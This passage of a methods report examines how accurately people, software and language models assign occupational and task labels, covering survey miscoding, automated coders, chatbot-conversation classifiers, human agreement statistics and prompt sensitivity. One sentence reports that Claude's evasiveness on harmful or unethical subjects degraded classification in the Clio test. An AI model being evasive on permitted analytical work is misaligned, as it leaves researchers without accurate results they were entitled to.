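For example, if coders correctly identify each of two equally sized occupations 90 percent of the time, a person who doesn't change occupation gets the same code twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and appears to move with probability 0.18. The researchers observe the 0.18 and work backward to the 90 percent. For a full matrix, they do this by taking its square root.

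This gives a unique answer only under three assumptions. Errors must depend only on the person's true occupation. Coders must classify workers in every occupation correctly more than half the time. For any two occupations, coders must also mistake equal numbers of workers in each for workers in the other, so that errors don't change the size of either occupation.

On these assumptions, about 10 percent of codes are wrong at the one-digit level and about 13 percent at the two-digit level. Coders correctly classify 93 percent of people in professional specialties but only 79 percent of laborers. They mistake 5 percent of laborers for machine operators and only 0.5 percent for managers, so most errors are between similar kinds of work. At the three-digit level, correcting for these errors lowers estimated yearly occupational mobility from about 45 percent to about 22 percent.

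The correction also differs by group. Among people who moved directly from one employer to another, it lowers apparent mobility by about a quarter, from 60 to 45 percent. Among people who had been with their employer for more than a year, about half of the apparent changes were false. An analyst therefore can't discount every figure by the same percentage, even when the same coders made the same kinds of mistakes across groups.

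The 10 percent is hard to reconcile with the 28 to 30 percent that Belloni and colleagues found in broad groups. The surveys and coders were different, and the Dutch participants were asked to describe their job only by name, although coders could also use their industry and training. But the American method also misses consistent errors. If coders misread a job title the same way every time, the worker's code never changes and no false move appears. The 10 percent is best read as an estimate of inconsistent errors only, with an unknown number of consistent errors in addition.

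### Software that codes occupations

Coding by hand is slow and expensive, so agencies have long tried to automate it. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health built a system called NIOCCS, which was trained on a large set of manually coded jobs. *Feasibility and Reliability of Automated Coding of Occupation* (Helppie-McFall and Sonnega, 2018) tested it on 14,947 jobs that older Americans had listed in a mail survey.

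The NIOCCS software assigned an occupation to 70 percent of the jobs, while a professional coder assigned one to 96 percent. When both assigned a code, their codes matched on the detailed occupation 68 percent of the time and on the broader group 83 percent of the time. If uncoded jobs count as failures, the software matched the professional's detailed code for just under half of all the jobs.

Longer answers were also a problem for the software, NIOCCS, which worked best with one to three words per field and read no more than 250 characters. The researchers cancelled a planned test because interviewers' descriptions of employers' businesses in the survey's 2010 to 2016 waves were too long.

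Results for other programs depend heavily on the input. Helppie-McFall and Sonnega report that a simple word-matching program for Washington State death certificates coded at least 96 percent of entries and matched the manual code for 89 percent. Patel and colleagues (2012) used an earlier coding program on archival health-study records and found 73 percent agreement for detailed occupations and 89 percent for major groups.

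Some programs also rate the certainty of each code they assign. CASCOT, the software that Belloni and colleagues used, gives each code a score from 1 to 100, and vague entries such as "Teacher" or "Engineer" score below 40. In its developers' tests, 80 percent of records scored above 40, and 80 percent of those matched high-quality manual codes. Human coders can concentrate on the records with low scores.

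The Health and Retirement Study, which supplied the NIOCCS test data, was developing a tool that suggests five occupations to the coder. In early results, the top suggestion matched an expert's choice 50 percent of the time, and one of the five matched 76 percent of the time. The tool was much better at listing plausible occupations than at choosing among them. A chat classifier that first retrieves the closest O*NET tasks and then picks one has to make the same kind of difficult choice.

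### What finer categories cost

Modern language models can read far more text than NIOCCS, but they also lose accuracy when the categories get narrower. *EHR-BENCH* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on Chinese recruitment tasks. In one task, the models placed job postings in a three-level tree of occupations with 18 categories at the top. The prompt contained the whole tree. Every model's accuracy was 15 to 20 percentage points lower when the first and second levels both had to be correct than when only the first did.

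Every model showed this loss, even though the models differed a good deal in overall ability, so the categories themselves may be part of the cause. If two recruiters could reasonably put a posting in different second-level categories, a model that picks the one missing from the answer key is marked wrong. Human experts confirmed the answer key, but other models had helped to propose the labels, so the key is not fully independent of how language models classify.

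The models did even worse on résumés than on job postings. They scored 59 to 67 out of 100 on résumés and 72 to 81 on job postings, with partial credit for getting the upper levels right. A résumé often covers several jobs, so choosing one occupation for it resembles choosing one task for a conversation that covers several requests. However, the two sets of documents also differ in other ways, and language models wrote many of the résumés.

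The table shows how agreement or accuracy in the other studies varied with the level of detail of the occupational categories. The rows use different classifications, so only figures within the same row can be compared.

| What was compared | Finer categories | Broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' and company's descriptions, coded independently (Mathiowetz) | 52% (three digits) | 76% (one digit) |
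| NIOCCS and a professional coder (Helppie-McFall and Sonnega) | 68% | 83% |
| Earlier software and manual coding (Patel and colleagues) | 73% | 89% |
| Estimated share of CPS codes that are correct (Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues) | 87% (two digits) | 90% (one digit) |

Agreement fell only slightly in the last row because the step was small, from 13 groups to a few dozen. When Mathiowetz's coders went from one digit to three, agreement fell 24 points. O*NET's task statements are much finer than any classification in the table, so agreement at three digits probably overstates how well a classifier can pick the one statement that describes a user's job.

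### How well O*NET describes the work

Errors can come from the list of occupations itself, as well as from matching text to it. Helppie-McFall and Sonnega describe O*NET as a compilation of worker surveys, expert assessments and tests. Its ratings summarize an occupation as a whole, so they can be wrong for a particular worker even when the occupation code is right. The ratings also affect the dashboards directly. Microsoft's applicability scores, for example, weight each activity by its rated importance to the occupation.

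Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues indirectly tested O*NET's precision. They used two measures of how similar any two occupations are. The first came from 120 of O*NET's task ratings, condensed into 25 dimensions. The second came from the confusion matrix, on the theory that coders mix up occupations that involve similar work. They then checked which measure better predicted the occupations that people actually move between, after correcting those moves for miscoding.

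For occupations that were close or moderately close, the coders' mistakes predicted moves better than O*NET did. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues suggest that O*NET does not separate very similar occupations well from roughly similar ones. Condensing the ratings may have removed useful detail, and the test used ratings rather than the task statements that chat classifiers use. Still, most of a classifier's difficult choices are between similar categories, and O*NET performed worst on similar occupations.

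Lists of occupations also go out of date. The Health and Retirement Study coded its early interviews with the 1980 census list, which had plenty of detail on manufacturing, little on services, and nothing on the many occupations that later arose with computers. To compare those interviews with later ones, researchers had to merge categories. One scheme reduced the 535 occupations of the 2010 list to 192, of which 22 were catch-all groups such as "other managers". Helppie-McFall and Sonnega warn that O*NET measures for these groups may contain significant error, because each group combines quite different jobs.

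Coverage can also be incomplete. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues had to combine some occupations because O*NET had no match for every census code they used. In a survey, work without its own category tends to end up under "other", where an analyst can see that something is missing. If a classifier must choose a task statement even when none exists for a new kind of work, that work raises the share of whichever older task sounds most similar, and the analyst can't see the gap from the results.

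### From job descriptions to conversations

Chat classifiers would benefit from being able to decline to assign a code, as survey coders can. The German agencies could declare a response uncodeable, NIOCCS left 30 to 40 percent of jobs blank, and CPS coders referred about 17 percent of cases. Handa and colleagues gave Claude no such option, so their data contain no count of the conversations that fit none of the tasks. That count would have been a useful measure of how well O*NET covers what people type.

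Carrying the old code forward to prevent false changes is harder to apply to AI conversations. It made sense for jobs because most people have the same occupation this month as last month, which is also why researchers could see at once that a monthly change rate of 32 percent was absurd. A chatbot user, however, may debug a script in the morning and draft a letter in the afternoon. If the labels change often, nobody can tell from the labels alone whether the user switched tasks or the classifier was inconsistent, and carrying the last label forward would erase real changes of task. A company could ask users for their occupation once and carry that forward, but it would still need to label each conversation separately.

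Using broader categories may also help less with chats than with surveys. Survey coders mostly confuse similar jobs, and many similar jobs belong to the same broad group, so many of these errors disappear in the group's total. Similar O*NET tasks are often scattered across groups, so a wrong choice can move a conversation to another part of the economy. For example, Somerstep and colleagues found translation requests under protective services, an error that adding up the major groups would not have corrected.

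Conversations are in one respect easier to classify than survey answers. A coder who reads "administrator" on a survey form has to guess what the person does all day, whereas a request to fix a broken formula contains the task itself. Survey error rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier can recognize the topic of a chat, which researchers have to test by having people label real conversations. The survey error rates are much more relevant when a dashboard converts the topic into an occupation, because the classifier then has to do the same task as survey coders, usually without a job title, an employer or anyone to ask.

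## Whether human annotators agree with each other and with the model

Anthropic reports that people found 86 percent of its most specific task labels acceptable. Microsoft reports an average kappa of about 0.40 between its annotators and its classifier. The two classifiers could be about equally accurate even though Anthropic's result looks better, because the companies asked their annotators different questions and scored the answers differently.

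### Approving the model's label

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by following Claude's path through the tree of tasks and judging the label at each level. They found the label acceptable in 143 conversations (95.3 percent) at the top level, 137 (91.3 percent) at the middle level and 129 (86 percent) at the bottom, where the labels are O*NET's own task statements. Claude can't go back up the tree, so if every early mistake carried through to the bottom, seven conversations first went wrong at the top level, six at the middle and eight at the bottom.

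The judges saw Claude's label and only had to say whether it was acceptable. Labels are fairly easy to accept because O*NET contains many near-duplicate tasks. For example, one task is diagnosing and resolving hardware, software and network problems, and another is initial debugging by reviewing configuration files, logs or code. Handa and colleagues call the two functionally very similar, and a reasonable judge would approve either for a conversation about a crashed server.

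Approval tests also miss omissions. If Claude labels the teacher's conversation about grades as computer support, a judge could accept the label even though it leaves out the note to the parents, and the test would record no error. The appendix on the test doesn't report how many people judged each conversation or how often they agreed, so it is hard to know whether stricter judges would have approved far fewer labels.

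### Labeling without seeing the model's answer

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft had three of the study's authors independently label 195 conversations. For each conversation, the annotators read the text and marked every matching IWA in two lists of 20 candidates, one for the user's goal and one for the AI's action. Ten candidates in each list were the IWAs most similar to GPT-4o's summary of the conversation, and the other ten were drawn at random from the next 90 most similar. The team used 95 of the conversations to improve its prompts and did not use the other 100 until the classifier had finished all its full-scale runs.

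On those 100 test conversations, annotators agreed with each other more than with the classifier on average, with a mean kappa of about 0.51 between annotators and 0.40 between an annotator and the classifier. Kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.41, 0.51 and 0.58 for the user's goal and 0.49, 0.50 and 0.57 for the AI's action. Between the classifier and each annotator, it was 0.35, 0.38 and 0.44 for goals and 0.34, 0.39 and 0.53 for actions.

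The classifier did about as well on the test conversations as on the 95 used for tuning, so the team had not just fitted the prompts to the tuning set. They may still have fitted them to the annotators, since the same three people labeled both sets. The test could also miss some errors because all the candidates came from the 100 IWAs closest to GPT-4o's summary of the conversation. If the summary was wrong, the right activity may not have been on the annotators' list. No one checked whether the classifier wrongly accepted any of the other 232 IWAs.

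People labeled 149 conversations from the public WildChat collection for OpenAI's 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, according to Thoughtful Technologist's blog review of the same name. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a kappa of only 0.27 between OpenAI's two annotators on a task similar to the one in their own study. Agreement may have been low because OpenAI's annotators, like its classifier, may have had to choose a single IWA from all 332. That would have been harder than the task for Microsoft's annotators, who worked from a short list and could pick several.

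*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) adapts Anthropic's tree to classify 177,436 tools that AI agents can use, such as functions for editing a file or sending an email. Developers publish these tools in bundles called MCP servers. For a blind test with outside annotators, Stein recruited 14 people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Eight of them each sorted 100 tools into the tree's 12 top-level categories, and the other six each did the same with 100 servers.

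For tools, the annotators agreed with the model 74 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. For servers, agreement was 78 percent, but kappa was only 0.32. Stein uses Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two raters, and describes the 0.32 as agreement among people in the main text but as agreement with the model in the appendix. Kappa can be lower even when agreement is higher if one category dominates, because raters then agree more often by chance. If both server figures describe the same comparison, chance agreement would be about 68 percent for servers, compared with about 40 percent for tools.

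Anthropic's judges approved 95.3 percent of labels at the top level of a very similar tree, 17 to 21 percentage points above the agreement rate among Stein's annotators. Stein used a newer model, which should, if anything, have done better, so the blind design could plausibly explain much of the gap. Descriptions of software tools may also be harder to classify than conversations. Stein considers lower-level labels less reliable, partly because two different models agreed on fewer than 70 percent of them, and reports only the top-level categories and groups of occupations. Anthropic publishes shares for individual task statements.

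### How 86 percent and a kappa of 0.40 fit together

Microsoft's annotators made 2,000 yes-or-no decisions about user goals in the test set, 20 for each of 100 conversations. They rarely said yes. Tomlinson and colleagues give the match rate only as single-digit percentages, so this example assumes it was 3 percent and two raters disagreed on 70 of the 2,000 decisions.

| | Rater B: match | Rater B: no match |
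|---|---|---|
| Rater A: match | 25 | 35 |
| Rater A: no match | 35 | 1,905 |

The raters agree on 1,930 decisions, or 96.5 percent. By chance, they would both say yes with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 and both say no with probability 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409, so they would agree 94.18 percent of the time. Kappa is then

κ = (0.965 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.40

A rater who said no to everything would do even better on raw agreement, at 97 percent, but would have a kappa of 0.

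In the table, rater B agrees with 25 of rater A's 60 matches, or 42 percent. With a kappa of 0.51, the average between Microsoft's annotators, the same calculation gives 52 percent. These percentages barely change at other single-digit match rates, as long as both raters say yes equally often. So when one of Microsoft's annotators thought an activity applied, another annotator agreed about half the time, and the classifier agreed a little over 40 percent of the time.

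The same classifier could score much higher on an approval test than on a blind test. Suppose four activities describe a conversation reasonably well. An annotator lists two of them and the model lists two, with one in common. In a blind test, only half of the model's labels match the annotator's. But if the annotator sees the model's two labels and judges whether each is acceptable, they may well accept both.

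The approval rate therefore measures how often a label is defensible. Blind agreement matters more for task shares because it measures how much the label depends on who assigns it. If two tasks fit a set of conversations equally well and the classifier always picks the same one, every label is defensible, but that task's share is too high and the other's is too low.

### What 150 conversations can show

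With 129 acceptable labels out of 150, the standard error is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 150) ≈ 0.028

This gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 80 to 91 percent. The interval accounts only for chance in which 150 conversations were sampled, not for differences between these conversations and ordinary ones or between lenient and strict judges.

The share of acceptable labels can also vary widely between kinds of work, even when the overall rate is 86 percent. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37.2 percent of the main sample. If the validation sample had the same mix and 96 percent of the computer and mathematical labels were acceptable, only about 80 percent of the other labels would be acceptable.

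The sample of 150 conversations is too small to give a useful error rate for individual tasks. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common task on Claude in November 2025 was modifying software to correct errors, at 6 percent of conversations. A sample of 150 would contain about nine of these. Even if all nine labels were acceptable, the true error rate for that task could be as high as 28 percent. Most of the more than 3,000 tasks in that edition are far rarer. A task with a share of 0.1 percent has an 86 percent chance of not appearing in the sample.

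Measuring one label's accuracy to within five percentage points would take about 185 conversations if the accuracy is near 86 percent. Doing this for all 332 IWAs would take more than 61,000 human judgments. A company could reduce this number by checking only its most common labels, or by choosing conversations so that rare labels appear more often. It could then use the results to correct the published shares.

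Microsoft's test is also small. At a match rate of 3 percent, the margin of error around a single kappa of 0.40 is about 0.14 in either direction, and larger if errors tend to occur together in the same conversation. Some of the differences between annotators may be due to chance. At that rate, each annotator would find about 60 matches spread over 332 IWAs, which is too few to show which activities the classifier gets wrong.

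### Easier and harder labels

Broad descriptions of a conversation are the easiest to agree on. Wan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of human annotators with a kappa of 0.70 for the subject area, such as entertainment or law and politics, and 0.57 for the user's purpose, such as looking up a fact. A consensus is easier to match than one person's labels because it removes some individual quirks. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) based two of their classifiers on this work when they studied how people's use of Bing Copilot changes over time.

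Handa and colleagues also checked 150 labels for how people work with Claude. Claude chose each label from five options, which Anthropic sorts into automation and augmentation, and the judges found that it had picked the best one in 90.7 percent of cases. In samples of this size, that is not reliably different from the 86 percent of O*NET task labels judged acceptable. But picking the best label is a stricter standard than picking an acceptable one, so these labels are probably easier to assign than O*NET tasks.

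It can also be hard to tell whether a message is for work. Thoughtful Technologist points out that someone learning Python might be doing so out of interest or to change careers, and the message may not reveal which. The examples in OpenAI's prompt are easier. "Rewrite this HR complaint" is work, and "does ice reduce pimples?" is not. The reviewer also tried the prompt on an invented work conversation that ended with a casual remark, and the model labeled it as not work. This matters less than the review suggests, because OpenAI counts messages rather than conversations, so the error affects only one message.

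In Anthropic's first study, Handa and colleagues rated each conversation as explicitly, likely, possibly or not coursework. Coursework made up 5 or 10 percent of the sample depending on the level of confidence they required, a difference that a yes-or-no label would have hidden.

Judging how well a conversation went is much harder. Thoughtful Technologist reports that OpenAI's annotators reached a kappa of only 0.13 on interaction quality. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. The two annotators agreed on 62 percent of the sample, with a kappa of 0.25, and the model agreed with one of them on 52 percent and with the other on 39 percent.

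That sample deliberately included many conversations with rare labels. When Hicke and Tomlinson reweighted it to reflect how often the model assigns each label, they estimated that the first person would agree with the model on 72 percent of conversations and the second on 81 percent. Reweighting alone raised the second person's figure from 39 percent. Comparing raw agreement between studies therefore requires knowing how the researchers chose the conversations.

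Many conversations that the model had labeled incomplete had no concrete task, such as when the user only typed "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson now treat the label as a sign of how concrete the task was. This changes the label's meaning considerably, since a chatbot can fail to complete a concrete task.

Microsoft's scope label, which rates how much of an activity the chatbot can help with on a six-point scale, has similar problems. Tomlinson and colleagues measured agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 between annotators, and from 0 to 0.49 between an annotator and the model. For user goals, two annotators' ratings differed by 0.94 points on average, and the model's differed from an annotator's by 1.06 points. Random ratings would differ by about 1.94 points.

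| Label | Who is compared | Kappa | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject area | Model and human consensus | 0.70 | Hicke and Tomlinson |
| User's purpose | Model and human consensus | 0.57 | Hicke and Tomlinson |
| Conversation topic | People | 0.46 | Thoughtful Technologist |
| Work activities, Copilot | People | 0.41 to 0.58 | Tomlinson and colleagues |
| Work activities, Copilot | Model and each person | 0.34 to 0.53 | Tomlinson and colleagues |
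| Work activities, ChatGPT | People | 0.27 | Tomlinson and colleagues |
| Task completion | People | 0.25 | Hicke and Tomlinson |
| Task completion | Model and each person | 0.12 and 0.29 | Hicke and Tomlinson |
| Interaction quality | People | 0.13 | Thoughtful Technologist |

The studies used different conversations and instructions, so small differences between rows mean little. A short list of categories doesn't guarantee agreement either. Stein's annotators chose between only two options when they judged whether a server gives an agent access to a narrow or a general environment, and they agreed with the model 72 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.3. Agreement rose to 81 percent, with a kappa of 0.7, when they judged whether a tool reads data, analyzes it or changes something, because reading and editing are easier to tell apart than narrow and general environments.

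Microsoft's AI applicability score uses both completion and scope, so the weak agreement on those labels makes its rankings of occupations less reliable. Two findings reduce this concern. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the score depends mainly on which activities people use Copilot for, with completion and scope making smaller adjustments. They also found that activities with higher completion rates tended to get a larger share of thumbs-up ratings (correlation above 0.75). Averaging over thousands of conversations can also partly cancel the errors in individual ones.

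Anthropic relies on a similar argument for the nine classifiers it introduced in January 2026, which estimate task success, how long the task would take a person, and whether it is for work, coursework or personal use, among other things. Appel and colleagues compared the classifiers with one researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations, then revised some and dropped others that did poorly. For task success, a simple question produced ratings closer to the researcher's than a detailed one did.

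The chapter describes the surviving classifiers as "directionally accurate", meaning that higher values should generally go with more of the thing measured. As evidence, it shows that the years of schooling needed to understand users' prompts rise with the education of workers in the matching occupations. But it gives no agreement rates and doesn't mention a separate test set like Microsoft's.

Directional accuracy may be enough to rank tasks by difficulty, but it is weaker support for a figure such as the 67 percent success rate on Claude.ai, or for the gap between that and the 49 percent in API traffic. Appel and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because chat users can clarify and correct. But they checked the classifiers on real chats for Claude.ai and on internal and synthetic data for the API, so the gap may also arise because the classifier rates equally successful work differently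 in the two kinds of text.

### Two readings of low human agreement

A kappa of 0.40 between a person and the model, compared with 0.51 between two people, can be read as showing that the classifier is nearly as good as a human annotator and that we shouldn't expect it to do much better. Some of Microsoft's results fit this reading. For the AI's action, the classifier agreed with one annotator at 0.53, which was higher than the agreement within two of the three pairs of human annotators.

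The other reading is that many conversations have no correct label. Tomlinson and colleagues lean toward this view. They write that one can often make a compelling case both that an IWA applies and that it doesn't, so they found even moderate agreement encouraging. David Deming, a co-author of OpenAI's 2025 study, calls classifying messages "an art rather than a science" in his newsletter, forklightning, partly because researchers rarely see the full context of a request.

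Annotators may disagree because they sometimes miss the correct category or because no correct category exists, and both explanations can be true. If a correct category exists, a vote among several annotators should get closer to it, and so should a better model. If none exists, adding annotators will only measure the disagreement more precisely. A new model might then agree more with one person's labels, but only by reproducing that person's habits.

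For IWAs, overlap between categories explains more of the disagreement than annotator error does. Microsoft's annotators were researchers on the study who knew the taxonomy and worked from a short list, so carelessness or ignorance probably doesn't explain their kappa of 0.51. A request to explain a tax form, for example, may fit getting information, interpreting a document and preparing a financial record.

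Missing context adds another kind of uncertainty, because annotators could all agree that a user was preparing a tax return and still not know whether it was their own or a client's.

A classifier that matches human performance therefore produces labels about as defensible as one person's, but its task shares could still be inaccurate. A company could check how much this matters by computing the shares separately from each annotator's labels. If all the annotators put writing well ahead of data analysis, for instance, that ranking can hold even if kappa is low. A ranking that changes with the annotator reflects a labeling convention more than what users did.

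### Who can read the conversations

Privacy rules largely determine who can check the labels and on which conversations. Microsoft ruled out external annotators because the data were too sensitive, even after software had removed personal details, so the people who designed the classifier also judged it. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, its researchers can read conversations on which users have submitted feedback. Handa and colleagues used these conversations, as did Appel and colleagues. Handa and colleagues concede that such conversations probably differ from ordinary ones but consider them more reliable than public datasets. People may be more likely to leave feedback when their request was clear and the chatbot clearly met it or failed to, which would also make these conversations easier to label.

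Deming says that OpenAI's team instead checked each of its classification prompts against human judgments of messages from WildChat, a public dataset. OpenAI later reused those prompts for its Signals dashboard, and its researchers did not view the raw text of users' messages. The company describes the resulting columns as "inferred behavioral categories". *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of business customers, used task labels for 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations, and no researcher manually reviewed any individual customer's messages.

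WildChat is a questionable substitute for data from assistants such as Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users resemble the most active Copilot users and that much of the later data consists of near-identical prompts that appear to be program-generated. In the part they analyzed, which ends before those prompts became dominant, requests to generate text rose from 23 to 55 percent, compared with a rise from 6 to 12 percent in Copilot. A classifier that handles WildChat's long writing requests well might do worse on the short factual questions that made up about half of Copilot use.

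Anthropic also used WildChat to develop classifiers for an analysis of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. In an appendix, it describes revising its definitions and prompts in two pilot studies until people and Claude agreed more than 80 percent of the time. If it measured agreement on the same conversations it used for the revisions, the final figure is probably too high. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing on conversations it had not used for revisions. Eighty percent agreement is also easy to reach for a rare category, because people and the model can agree that most conversations do not belong to it.

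Researchers who use only public data don't face these restrictions. Stein could hire outsiders because anyone may read the descriptions of MCP tools. Somerstep and colleagues, who matched WildChat conversations to O*NET tasks, could have done the same, but the validation in their main text uses no human labels. They checked whether entries close together in O*NET's hierarchy also have similar embeddings, and found a correlation of 0.25 for the model they used, compared with 0.20 for Anthropic's. The embeddings therefore reflect O*NET's structure only weakly. This check doesn't show whether a person reading the conversations would choose the same tasks, but anyone could test that because the conversations and code are public.

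## What changes when the same conversations are classified again

Researchers can also test a classifier without human judges by running it again on the same conversations with a different model, prompt or set of rules. Any change in the labels then comes from the classifier, because the conversations haven't changed. Researchers can instead write artificial conversations on chosen topics and count how many the classifier labels correctly.

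### Artificial conversations with known topics

Anthropic's task labels come from Clio, a system that summarizes conversations, groups similar summaries and has Claude name the groups. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, all generated by Claude. They chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and theological questions, and Claude proposed narrower subjects within each. Claude then wrote several opening messages for each subject, with the length, tone and language varied at random, and continued each conversation as if answering a real user.

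Clio grouped the conversations without access to the topics. The researchers then gave it the list of 20 topics, and it assigned one to each group. The assigned topic was correct for 94 percent of the conversations, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7 percent in Georgian to 95.4 percent in English. Each language had about 1,300 conversations, which gives a margin of error of a little over one point, so accuracy in most of the languages in between is statistically indistinguishable.

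Accuracy was 84 percent on a second set of conversations, about harmful or unethical subjects. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness hurt the classification and the quality of the artificial conversations. They also point to overlapping categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. Overlap between categories is a bigger problem in O*NET.

The 94 percent figure probably overstates how well Clio handles real conversations. Claude wrote each artificial conversation to fit a subject, so the subject is usually clear, and the Claude models Clio uses may interpret Claude's phrasing easily. Real users make typos, leave out context and change the subject. When Tamkin and colleagues checked summaries of 200 real conversations by hand, the main failure was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics. The artificial conversations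 are unlikely to reveal this failure because each was developed from one message on one subject.

The test also provides little evidence about fine distinctions, because telling financial planning from theology is much easier than choosing between two O*NET tasks that both involve fixing software.

### A different model

In Stein's study of agent tools, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on fewer than 70 percent of the lower-level labels. Stein found that combining the labels into SOC occupational groups was about as reliable as using the 12 top-level categories, which means many of the disagreements must have been between tasks in the same group.

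Models still disagree when the list of categories is shorter. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), three open-weight models sorted the same 100 sessions with coding assistants into 16 types of task. Each pair of models agreed on an average of 76.1 percent of the sessions. The types include "refactor", for improving the structure of code, and "transformation", for converting it to another format, language or library version. A request to update old code and tidy it up could reasonably go under either.

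Agreement between two models puts an upper limit on their accuracy. If each conversation has exactly one correct label, at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so

average accuracy ≤ (1 + agreement) / 2

At 70 percent agreement, the two models' average accuracy can't exceed 85 percent, and for the coding sessions the limit is 88 percent. There is no lower limit, because two models can agree on every label and always be wrong. If several labels are acceptable, the upper limit doesn't apply, and low agreement may only mean that the models tend to choose different acceptable labels.

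*The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites a reanalysis of fourteen published studies in other fields, in which agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, this statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Differences in the categories probably explain part of this range. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), eleven models used several existing schemes to classify questions that students had asked chatbots. One scheme produced particularly low agreement on one set of questions because it had been designed for a different setting. O*NET is similarly mismatched to chatbot conversations because its tasks describe what people do in their jobs.

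### Prompts, definitions and lists of options

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft found that GPT-4o could judge 20 IWAs in one prompt without losing accuracy, but that longer lists made its classifications worse. They checked this against human labels, so the result is evidence about accuracy as well as consistency. In Anthropic's original tree, Claude picks from about 40 options on average at each of the two lower levels. Microsoft's limit may not apply there, because picking one option from a list differs from judging each one, but Anthropic could test this by splitting the lists.

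The order of the options seems to matter less. In the experiment with students' questions, changing the order of the labels made little difference. Handa and colleagues shuffled the options when they built the tree and when they labeled skills, in case Claude favored certain positions.

Rewording a prompt can change the results substantially even when its meaning stays the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares several phrasings of one prompt. Rearranging the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other phrasings, while substituting synonyms shifted them by only about 3 points, which could have been due to chance. Jingyuan Liu also found that equivalent prompts produced different labels, and argues in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) that researchers should calibrate prompts as they would any other measuring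 instrument.

Some of this instability arises because the conversations are ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran 64 versions of a prompt on each text. The labels generally varied more on texts that people also disagreed about, though this pattern was stronger in some models than in others. A new prompt would therefore probably keep the label of an obvious debugging session and change the labels of conversations that could fit two tasks. If most of those changes go in the same direction, the tasks' shares of conversations change too.

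Changing a definition is different from rephrasing it, because the new labels may correctly describe a different concept. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) describes a way to separate the two effects by replacing only the definition in the prompt and comparing the resulting change in labels with the change from a paraphrase. The same design could show how much of the gap between companies' figures for work use comes from their different definitions of work.

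Tomlinson and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they used GPT-5 to decide which occupations consist mainly of information work or knowledge work. They ran it once with their own definitions and once with an instruction to use "standard economic definitions". The two runs agreed on 86 percent of occupations for information work and 91 percent for knowledge work. These were yes-or-no questions about whole occupations, which should be easier than choosing among hundreds of activities.

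Anthropic's two checks of its own results provide little evidence about labeling errors. Handa and colleagues first tried assigning up to three labels to each conversation, but they gave no figures for that test. They also counted accounts instead of conversations, but kept the same labels.

### How far a percentage can move

In the most thorough of these experiments, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions constant and varied three things: whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, and in which order; whether it saw one tweet or six at a time; and whether it had to state its confidence. This gave 12 designs, any of which a careful researcher might have chosen. They ran each model three times on each design.

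When the same model classified the conversations again with the same design, agreement between runs was very high, with a median kappa of 0.91. The median fell to 0.76 between different designs, and to 0.54 when the model's labels were compared with the majority view of human annotators. A researcher who only repeated the same design might have concluded from the 0.91 that the labels could be trusted.

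The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent, depending on the model and design. The average across designs was 18.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 39.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how the 95 percent margin of error, in percentage points, grows as Reiter and colleagues add each source of variation.

| Variation included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
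| Sampling of tweets only | ±1.5 | ±1.7 |
| Plus repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| Plus task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| Plus choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

A larger sample reduces only the sampling error in the first row. With a million tweets, that error would fall to about a tenth of a point for hate speech, but the variation from design and model would remain. The same applies to a dashboard based on a million conversations.

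A design's effect is also hard to correct for in advance. Showing six tweets at a time raised the hate-speech share in three models and lowered it in four. Asking for confidence scores didn't help find the unstable labels, since the scores matched the model's own repeated answers better than human judgments. Asking for the scores also raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 points.

Hate speech is a subjective category, and the experiment didn't include Claude or Gemini, so these margins can't be applied directly to task shares. But IWAs also have blurred boundaries, and Microsoft's classifier agreed less with people (a kappa of about 0.40) than these models did. Until a company publishes a similar experiment on its own conversations, there is little reason to assume its percentages are much more stable. Human annotators' shares also varied between versions of the questionnaire,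 by about 3 points compared with about 5 for the models.

### When relabeling changes the conclusion

Researchers usually want labels so they can compare groups. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often a language model's labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They took 37 labeling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts, with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

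The table gives the error rates for the best model and for one of the smallest, treating the human labels as correct.

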